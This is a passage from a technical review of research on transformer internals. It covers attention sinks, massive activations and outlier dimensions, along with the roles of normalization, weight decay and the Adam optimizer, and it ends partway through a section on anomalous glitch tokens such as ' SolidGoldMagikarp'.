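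The explanations disagree most sharply about whether sinks carry information. Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks in the image model DINOv2. In the early and middle layers, sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, which is consistent with a no-op. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector, scaled up or down, to every token. They call this a broadcast. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero had little effect for the first group and a clear effect for the second. Adding gates removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

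In an ordinary language model, the first token can't broadcast anything about the rest of the text, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. At most it can pass on its own identity or a constant. Periods and line breaks can attend to the tokens before them, so some of the sinks in the middle of a text could be broadcasts. Fesser and colleagues also replaced the values of broadcast sinks with those of other sinks, which disturbed the image model much less than inserting an ordinary token's value. Much of what these sinks pass on may therefore be the same. Swapping the values of periods between texts would run the same test in a language model.

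## Why massive activations grow during training

The benefit of attention sinks to a model doesn't explain why some of its activations reach the thousands, because once the values are large, normalization means further growth hardly affects the sink. A full account has to explain why training produces these massive activations, why they grow so large, and why they eventually stop growing.

### Storing a bias

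Mingjie Sun and colleagues propose that the model uses the first token and delimiters to store constants that attention needs but the architecture doesn't provide. The first token works because it is visible from every position, and delimiters work because they carry little meaning for the large values to overwrite.

To test this, they gave every head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token. The head's output becomes

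$$\sum_j a_j v_j + a' v'$$

where $a'$ is the attention weight that $k'$ receives. They trained three small GPT-2 models, which all performed equally well. The ordinary model developed massive activations, and so did one with an extra learned token at the start of every text. The model with $k'$ and $v'$ did not. The extra token probably failed because it has only one residual stream, which must supply suitable keys and values to every head in every layer, whereas $k'$ and $v'$ are separate parameters for each head.

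This is good evidence that massive activations substitute for something, but the experiment added a key and a value together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The gpt-oss models come close to testing the key alone, since their extra softmax term acts somewhat like a key without a value. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that these models still have massive activations and BOS sinks, and suggest that the models need the missing value. But the reason could instead be the lack of a query-dependent score, because the extra term is a single number per head, while a real key's score depends on the query. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' models, gates that ignored the input also left sinks and massive activations in place.

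Another idea is that massive activations result from using one residual stream both as a scratchpad and to hold the answer. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula gave the model a separate answer stream, and the outlier appeared there again. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the outlier, but that conclusion seems too strong. The model may simply have copied it, since the answer stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as the identity, and the outlier was in channel 22 of both. In the same study, normalizing queries and keys reduced the outlier from 28 to 7 times the median and removed its concentration on the first token, at about the same perplexity.

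### Shrinking a gradient

The size of massive activations matters more in the backward pass than in the forward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for each number in the network, which measures how the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Training then uses these gradients to adjust the weights. Chen, Lin and Yao argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that attention sinks concentrate gradients on the first token and that massive activations weaken those gradients.

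If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output at position $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

The attention weights that carry information forward from a token also carry gradients back to it. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention. Any component their gradients share then reaches the first token 500 times as strong as it is in one of those gradients. Even if the gradients were independent, their weighted sum would typically be about 16 times as long as one of them.

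Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the input to attention in two models of their own and four public ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens, a pattern they call a gradient sink. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys.

To reach earlier layers through the attention block, the gradient has to pass back through RMSNorm. If $x$ is the vector before normalization, $g_y$ the gradient at the output, and $\gamma$ the vector of learned scales, then

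$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert, \qquad \text{rms}(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

Making $x$ a hundred times longer makes this bound a hundred times smaller, because RMSNorm preserves only direction and a small change barely turns a long vector. In trained models, normalization shrank the gradient most at the tokens with the largest activations, so the total gradient in the residual stream hardly changed from block to block.

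If massive activations are a response to this gradient, weakening it in another way should make them smaller without removing the sinks. Chen and colleagues tested this with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

The learned constant $C$ starts near the typical squared length of a value vector. V-scale leaves long value vectors and their gradients almost unchanged. The sink's value vector is short, so V-scale shrinks it and most of its gradient. If its squared length is $C/9$, for example, V-scale multiplies the vector by 0.1.

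In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average of its neighbors to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the first token's activations became clearly smaller. Both results held in a model with a billion parameters, where perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

V-scale also changes the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that shrank only the gradients of the value vectors and left the vectors themselves unchanged. Massive activations fell by a similar amount as with V-scale, and substantial sinks remained. This result is the strongest causal evidence for any of the accounts, because the control computes the same function as an ordinary transformer with the same weights.

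McClendon and colleagues support part of this account. They removed large channels one at a time and found that the first token's gradient changed in inverse proportion to the length of its whole vector. Removing the largest channel had no effect beyond its contribution to that length. Normalization therefore explains why a long vector receives less gradient, but not why the length comes from a few channels.

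The argument also doesn't explain why training would make the vector longer. Training moves the weights toward lower loss, and a smaller gradient doesn't in itself lower the loss. Perhaps large updates keep disturbing the first token until its vector is long enough to withstand them. The inequality also gives only a sufficient length for the vector, so it predicts neither a maximum nor a later decline.

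The 7-billion-parameter experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues fit this explanation less well. When they counted the loss only at late positions, sinks became rarer, which should have reduced the gradient at the first token, but the largest activation grew. Measuring gradients in those models would show whether the remaining sinks received larger gradients. Chen and colleagues studied only dense Llama-like models and did not rule out a role for the optimizer or the data.

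### Channels that later blocks read weakly

Any block after the one that writes a massive activation could subtract it, but the middle blocks don't. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose that this is because these blocks write to the massive channels but barely read from them, so the activation doesn't trigger a correction.

For a matrix that reads the residual stream, let $G_{kk}$ be the sum of its squared weights on channel $k$, and $\bar G$ the average of this sum over all channels. Their blindness score is

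$$\frac{1}{1+G_{kk}/\bar G}$$

The score is 0.5 for a channel with average weights and 1 for a channel whose weights in the matrix are zero. The measurements cover four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, three Llama-style and one Qwen3, and use each channel's highest score in any layer. The last column shows the weights that correspond to the median scores.

| Matrix | Score for massive channels | Squared weight compared with average |
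|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.70–0.78 | 28–43% |
| Queries | 0.63–0.66 | 52–59% |
| Feed-forward inputs | 0.59–0.66 | 52–69% |
| Keys | 0.53–0.59 | 69–89% |
| Outputs (writing) | 0.49–0.51 | 96–104% |

"Blindness" is too strong a word for this. Even the value matrices keep about half the normal weight on these channels once we take the square root. After normalization, a massive entry can still be a thousand times larger than the others, so halving its weight leaves it dominant. The order of the matrices is informative, though. A sink needs a distinctive key and a short value vector, so we would expect the model to read the massive channels more through its keys than through its values. (A second measure, based on the directions a matrix ignores, does find strong blindness in the keys.)

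In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward blocks' blindness to the future massive channels became clear after 2,300 training steps, while the amplifier that writes the large values became clear only after 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this order doesn't prove causation, but it is evidence against the idea that blindness develops only as a reaction to a finished amplifier.

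They then trained versions of this model in which certain matrices could not become blind. Forcing the value matrices to read all channels equally lowered the largest activation only from 2,270 to about 2,100. Fixing the feed-forward input matrices lowered it to 681, and perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. They conclude that the blindness moves to other matrices. But those matrices already separated massive channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly in the unmodified model, so the blindness may have stayed where it was. Either way, no single reading matrix is responsible.

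The account addresses why massive activations persist, mostly in the middle layers. Some blocks near the end of the network do cancel the large values, so those blocks must be able to detect them somehow.

### Compression and robustness

Two other accounts look at what massive activations do to the network as a whole. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect them to "compression valleys", middle layers in which the vectors of all tokens seem to collapse onto a few directions. They stack these vectors into a matrix and compute its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, which measures how strongly the vectors share their main direction. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the other squared lengths, then

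$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors align with the first. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and a thousand others have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100,000, so a single direction accounts for at least 91% of the total, even if the other tokens have nothing in common.

In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. The attention sinks disappeared, and the matrix's entropy, which is low when one direction dominates, stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia models, massive activations, sinks and compression all appeared around training step 1,000. The researchers propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for the prediction. In support, they note that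 classifiers trained on a model's activations work best at 25% to 75% of its depth.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the model compresses the text. One long vector makes the matrix look compressed without changing any other vector. To test whether the text is compressed, one would have to leave out the first token and measure the rest. The removal experiment changed both the direction and the length of the BOS vector, so it can't show that length alone matters. Gemma 7B is an exception because all its token vectors start out long, and the model shortens the others instead of lengthening the first. The feature it shares with the other models is therefore the contrast in length between the first token and the rest.

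Fahradyan and colleagues propose a benefit that doesn't depend on attention. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and the distance from an input $x$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A huge entry in $x$ usually makes this distance large, so a small disturbance switches fewer units and the output changes more smoothly. They also found massive activations in image classifiers without attention, including a ResNet. Attention sinks can't be the cause there, so either large activations have several causes or the attention-based explanations describe a special case.

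Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. Accuracy without any attack also fell, from 63% to 26%, so the damage was not specific to robustness. The proof leaves out normalization, which limits every entry of a block's input to $\sqrt d$. In a pre-norm transformer, an activation's growth from 1,000 to 2,000 would therefore hardly move the block's input away from any boundary.

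### Which channels win and how large they get

None of these accounts predicts how massive activations grow over time. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* showed that the growth is regular, since a five-parameter curve closely fits the ratio of the largest value to the median across the layers of the Pythia models. The curve describes the growth but does not explain it. McClendon and colleagues looked for the cause using Pythia checkpoints and small models they trained themselves.

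The three largest first-token channels depend on the random seed:

| Model | Seed | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia 410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia 410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| Their 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| Their 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

In the default Pythia run, the three channels that ended up largest were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Many other channels were still fairly large at step 16,000, when the top three accounted for 55% of the first token's squared length. By the end of training, the top three accounted for 99%, because they had grown and the other channels had shrunk.

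Weight decay limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues took their 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. Without weight decay, the median activation at the first token kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. This shows that weight decay has a causal effect on the typical activation. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off instead of falling.

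They also varied the decay coefficient $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. With more weight decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and lower, with a height $m_{\text{peak}}$ of roughly

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling the decay therefore halves the peak. To explain this, they treat the peak as the point where the optimizer's push on the weights that write to the channel balances the pull of decay. If these weights grow in proportion to the activation $m$, the pull is proportional to $\lambda m$. A push proportional to $1/m$ then gives

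$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

The $1/m$ was chosen to match the measured exponent, so it is not a prediction. But a push of $c/m$ also implies that $m$ grows as the square root of time while decay is still negligible, and the length of the weights did grow this way before the peak.

It is tempting to identify this $1/m$ with the $1/\text{rms}$ in the gradient account, but the optimizer stands between them. AdamW, the standard optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a large update. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradients that maintain the large channels are about a hundred times too weak to balance weight decay, and only this rescaling makes them strong enough. (The same rescaling is a leading explanation for why outliers line up with single channels.)

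Shangwen Sun and colleagues' larger models fit the general pattern, since the largest activation was about three times as high without weight decay and half as high after twice as much training.

The balance equation applies only up to the peak, and the decline afterward is harder to explain. At the usual setting, the weights that write the massive activation kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. So the decline is not simply a result of weight decay shrinking these weights, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why the same weights produce less activation.

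They also couldn't explain why one large channel survives and another collapses. Among channels that were large early in Pythia 410M's training, the optimizer pushed about as strongly on those that later collapsed as on those that survived. The number of surviving channels also didn't depend on how much attention the sink received. An early random advantage may decide which channels survive, but nobody has identified what that advantage is.

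### Mechanism, function and origin

The stored-bias account addresses function, since it describes what massive activations provide to attention. The gradient account proposes that they serve a function during training and arise because of it. Its control experiment shows that gradients through the value vectors affect how large the activations become, but not why these gradients lead training to lengthen the vector. The unread-channel account mainly describes the mechanism by which the values survive from layer to layer, and its evidence on timing bears only indirectly on origin. Compression and robustness are effects of massive activations and might also be functions, but neither the compression account nor the robustness account has shown that training produces the activations for that benefit.

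The life-cycle study addresses origin most directly. It explains the peak size fairly well, but not the choice of channel. It is also compatible with the gradient account, since the balance equation does not specify the source of the push. One could test the connection by repeating the weight-decay experiment with Chen and colleagues' backward-only control. If gradients at the sink supply the push, the control should reduce the constant $c$ and lower the peak at every level of weight decay.

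## Outlier dimensions and how they differ from massive activations

Massive activations occur at a few tokens, but many transformers also have outlier dimensions, which are channels with unusually large values at nearly every token. Researchers described them in 2021 and 2022 while working on three problems: how many weights one can delete from a model, how to measure word similarity, and how to run large models with less memory. Each problem led to its own definition, but later papers often treat the three as one.

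### Normalization weights that BERT can't lose

The earliest definition is based on weights. BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it, so LayerNorm's learned scale and bias directly set the size of each channel in a layer's output. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) defined a channel as an outlier if its scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such channels out of 768, 308 and 381. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and the team had to loosen them to find outliers in two of its six models.

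Zeroing the scale and bias of these two channels in all 12 layers changes only 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random channels left the loss at 2.31. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing the outlier channels raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that removing both channels after fine-tuning BERT on language tests lowered its scores by 9 to 44 points. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered scores by less than 3 points, so a little further training can largely compensate for their removal.

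### One channel that decides how similar two words look

Researchers often compare two token vectors by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. Suppose two vectors have 768 channels. One channel is 30 in both, and the other 767 entries are random, each either 1 or −1. The products of the random entries nearly cancel, so the cosine is about

$$\frac{30\cdot 30}{30^2+767}=\frac{900}{1667}\approx 0.54$$

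although the vectors have nothing in common apart from one channel. Without that channel, their cosine would be close to 0. If the channel were 30 for one token and 10 for the other, the cosine would be 0.25, so differences in similarity would also mostly reflect this channel.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found both effects in four language models and called the responsible channels rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one channel averages 180, while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed this layer's most dominant channel and recomputed the cosine similarities, the new values explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

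Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers of such models represent word meaning badly, because cosine similarities in those layers hardly matched human judgments of similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the cosines agreed better with human judgments and the apparent decline in late layers disappeared.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the channels that dominate the cosine do not dominate the model's predictions. A difference between experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the damage to BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one channel at a time in just one of the last four layers, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed a channel in every layer, which also changes everything that later layers compute from it.

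### Large values and 8-bit arithmetic

The third definition comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides every value by the largest one, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. If the largest value is 3, then 0.2 becomes 8, but if the largest value is 60, it becomes 0 and is lost. Giving each token its own scale doesn't help when almost every token has a large value in the same channel.

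In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues (2022) counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because handling all larger values separately was enough to stop 8-bit conversion from reducing quality. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in the same six channels. Dettmers and colleagues kept such channels in 16-bit precision and converted the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits. With this method, a model with 13 billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.45, the same as at full precision. Its perplexity was 19.08 when they converted everything to 8 bits in the simplest way.

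They also reported that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. However, the growth was smooth when they plotted it against perplexity instead of size. Later work further weakened the case for a size threshold. Anthropic researchers found many outlier channels in a model with 200 million parameters, and McClendon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahmadian et al. in which outliers depended on how a model was trained and were not an inherent result of its size.

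### Few tokens or most tokens

A massive activation is an unusually large value at a particular token, while an outlier dimension is a channel whose values are unusually large at most tokens. The same channel can therefore contain massive activations and be an outlier dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on gated attention, describes an example in Qwen3-235B. Channels 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, so both contain massive activations. Only channel 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension as well.

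Channel 2533 of Llama 2 7B, which has a massive activation at the first token, may be a similar case. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues looked only at attention weights and found that this channel has unusually large weights in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Their method also picks out channels 308 and 381 in BERT. So we can't tell from the weights alone whether a channel is large at one token or at all of them.

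The two patterns can still occur separately. In Qwen3-Next, whose attention heads have gates, the largest activation is only 38.5, so there are no massive activations, but channel 1572 consistently has larger values than all other channels. Qiu and colleagues say the same of gpt-oss, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations in that family, so that example is doubtful.

### Token frequency

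One early explanation links the outliers in BERT to how common words are. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the values in BERT's two outlier channels correlate with how often the token at that position appears in the training data, much more strongly than values in random channels do. For channel 381, the correlation is strongest in the middle layers, where removing the channel also does the most damage. Channel 308's values track frequency in the early layers, but removing it does the most damage in the late ones.

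Removing both channels also erased the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps, which appear when many tokens attend to the same separator or punctuation mark. Separators and punctuation marks are very common, so frequency, outlier channels and attention sinks are connected in BERT. The evidence for the title's stronger claim, that frequency drives the outliers, is only correlational. Training the same model on text in which all tokens are about equally common would test that claim directly.

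Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in non-text models. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and suggested that this was because vocabularies of only 30 to 40 items contain few rare tokens. But an image classifier had two outlier channels, and removing them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the general cause of outliers.

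### A default guess

Newer work also found a link to frequency, but to the frequency of the next token. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a channel as an outlier if its typical value across 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. This gave between 4 and 38 channels per model, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. This fourth definition selects many channels that the older ones would miss. Massive activations are absent from the last layer, as expected if late blocks cancel them.

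The last layer's values go directly into the scores for the next token, where each token's score is

$$\sum_{k\in\text{outliers}} h_k u_k+\sum_{k\notin\text{outliers}} h_k u_k$$

with $h_k$ the value in channel $k$ and $u_k$ the token's weight for that channel. In Pythia 12B, the 36 outlier channels add about 5 to the score of "the" in contexts where "the" comes next. They add about as much when the model correctly predicts "States", but then the other 5,084 channels contribute enough to "States" to outweigh it. The outlier channels thus provide a nearly constant preference for common words, and the rest of the vector overrides it when the context calls for something else.

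The interventions support this. Zeroing the outlier channels in Pythia 12B lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When all the other channels were zeroed instead, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7% of the time. These results are not complicated by a later normalization step, as they could be if the channels were zeroed in the middle of the network. If the outlier channels' contribution is constant, replacing their values with their averages should hardly affect accuracy.

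Pythia's checkpoint at 500 training steps already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier channel. Many more appeared around step 3,000, and removing them began to hurt performance after that. So the model learned to favor these words by default before it moved that default into dedicated channels.

Only five of the eight models fit this account well. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, zeroing the outlier channels lowered accuracy by less than half a point. In Stable LM 12B it lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens, not more. The results are also the opposite of those for BERT, which predicts common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute this to BERT's different design and to different selection criteria. The channels in the middle of BERT and those at the end of Pythia may simply have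 different functions.

### Making the other channels smaller

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers shrink the other channels during normalization, a role that doesn't depend on words. In the earlier example with 768 channels, an outlier of 30 reduces the other entries from 1 to 0.68, and an outlier of 60 reduces them to 0.42. A model could therefore use one channel to control how strongly a token's other values enter the next block.

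If so, the outlier's own value should hardly matter to the next block. In the models Qiu and colleagues examined, the learned scales of RMSNorm are tiny for these channels, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. These small scales also suggest another reason to distrust cosines between raw vectors, which count such a channel in full even though the next block multiplies it by a number close to zero. In BERT, which normalizes after each block, the scales of the outlier channels are unusually large, so Kovaleva's definition doesn't carry over directly to current models.

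Qiu and colleagues tested this idea by training models with two billion parameters. Training failed when they capped activations at 100. With gated attention, which removes most of the need for massive activations, they could lower the cap to 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. When they instead added a learned gate after each normalization step, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951.

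They conclude that this kind of rescaling is essential for good training. When they replaced normalization with the DynamicTanh function, their model had a largest activation of 73 and a much worse loss of 2.216. However, Shangwen Sun and colleagues used the same function in a model with 7 billion parameters and matched the perplexity of their baseline. The poor result may therefore have more to do with training settings than with the missing outliers.

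### Why single channels: the Adam optimizer

A large value along some diagonal direction, spread over all channels, could serve all of these functions equally well. Nothing in the way blocks read and write favors single channels, so their prominence needs a separate explanation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for one in a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

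They measured the alignment with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. The vector in the cosine example, with one entry of 30 among 767 ones and minus ones, has a kurtosis of about 220.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause because it has a separate learned scale for each channel, but the outliers remained when all channels shared one scale. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were another possible cause. To test for this, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Kurtosis in the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3, which counted against rounding errors. The loss was the same as before, so models evidently don't need large values in single channels. By elimination,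 the team provisionally concluded that Adam, the usual optimizer, was the cause.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 10 to 1, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so it changes both equally, in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradients become 0.78 and −0.64. Adam then moves the weights by (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, unlike that of gradient descent.

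Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this directly. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and changed only the optimizer:

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (similar to Adam, without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
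| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam, their modification of Adam, rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's speed, but the updates are no longer tied to individual channels. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports the same result for gradient descent in a model with 12 million parameters. The 2023 conclusion was provisional, but together these experiments make it well supported, at least for small models.

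But changing the optimizer was not enough by itself. All models in the table have a single scale for all channels in their normalization, and they use softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that heads can attend to nothing. With the ordinary scale for each channel, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 381. Kaul and colleagues also compared the two changes in longer training runs:

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
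|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mainly reduced the extreme values at the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduced those at all other tokens. This is good evidence that the values at the first token and the channels that are large everywhere have partly different causes. In the Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam had no effect until softmax-1 was added. This contradicts Kaul and colleagues' stronger claim that first-token attention and outliers are unrelated.

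### Training without outliers

Larger training runs have since avoided outliers too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. They also gave each normalization layer a single scale shared across dimensions, and added a learned matrix after the embedding table to spread out large values. Excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers that is 0 for a normal distribution, was 0.04, compared with 1,819 in standard models. At 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes made training about 2% slower.

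As in the smaller experiments, the optimizer was only part of the remedy. Su and colleagues report that Muon alone left too many outliers in models of this size. Models trained with Muon therefore can't be assumed to be free of outliers, and Muon is now common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that it matched or beat Adam's standard variant in models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Scaling the network differently also seems to avoid outliers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) describes models with up to 13 billion parameters, scaled this way, whose block inputs have no outliers, though it doesn't identify how outliers arise in ordinary models.

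A kurtosis near 3 also doesn't prove that a dominant direction is gone, because it may only be spread over more channels. If we rotate the two vectors from the cosine example so that the shared 30 is spread evenly over all 768 channels, each channel gets only about 1.1. The outlier disappears and 8-bit rounding works well, but the cosine is still 0.54. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened in their GPT-2 with 350 million parameters. Their two changes lowered its largest value outside the first token from about 3,800 to 333. With 1,024 channels and a kurtosis of 3.1, a maximum of 333 implies typical values of around 100 and a vector about 3,000 long, not much shorter than before. The same estimate for their model with 1.4 billion parameters gives a vector less than a third as long as the original. Reporting vector lengths and average cosines alongside kurtosis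 would show whether a training method removes a dominant direction or only spreads it out.

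## Anomalous tokens and repeated tokens

Anomalous tokens are rare in ordinary text, unlike attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions, which occur in almost any text but are visible only in measurements of a model's internal values. Anyone can see the effect of an anomalous token by typing it into a chat window.

Rumbelow and Watkins found anomalous tokens by accident while clustering the embedding vectors of the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). They looked up the token nearest to the center of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but the same few strange strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

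A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat such strings, using 12 wordings of the request. Some replies were evasions such as "I can't hear you". Others were unrelated words, insults, or different words spelled out with hyphens. For " guiActiveUn", the model replied "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot". The replies varied even though they had set the temperature to 0, where a model always picks the most probable token and should give the same reply every time. They guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

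They tested the entire vocabulary on GPT-3, then tested the few thousand failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens, which they divided into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens are often fragments of common words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), showed three smaller models some examples of correct repetition and then gave them a new string to repeat, with English words and nonsense strings as controls. GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 words and all 100 nonsense strings. GPT-2 XL repeated 43 of the anomalous tokens, 98 of the words and 94 of the nonsense strings. Since both models repeated nearly all the nonsense strings, unfamiliar text doesn't explain the failures. A nonsense string reaches the model as several short, familiar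 tokens, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token that it can't read.

### Vocabulary items that training barely touched

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text into a new vocabulary item. A string that is common in that sample gets its own token, even if it hardly ever appears in the text used to train the model.

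Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this cause because many of the strings seemed to come from web shops, game logs and Reddit threads, which the developers may have left out of the training text. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) gives a likely example. GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL", and the token probably comes from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

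A token that never appears in training causes problems both as an input and as an output. If the model has separate input and output embedding tables, the token's row in the input table receives no gradient. At most, weight decay shrinks the row. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5% of its starting length. The row keeps its random initial direction, and normalization before the first block scales it back up, so the block receives a strong signal with no learned meaning.

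On the writing side, the gradient for the token's row $u_i$ in the output table is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

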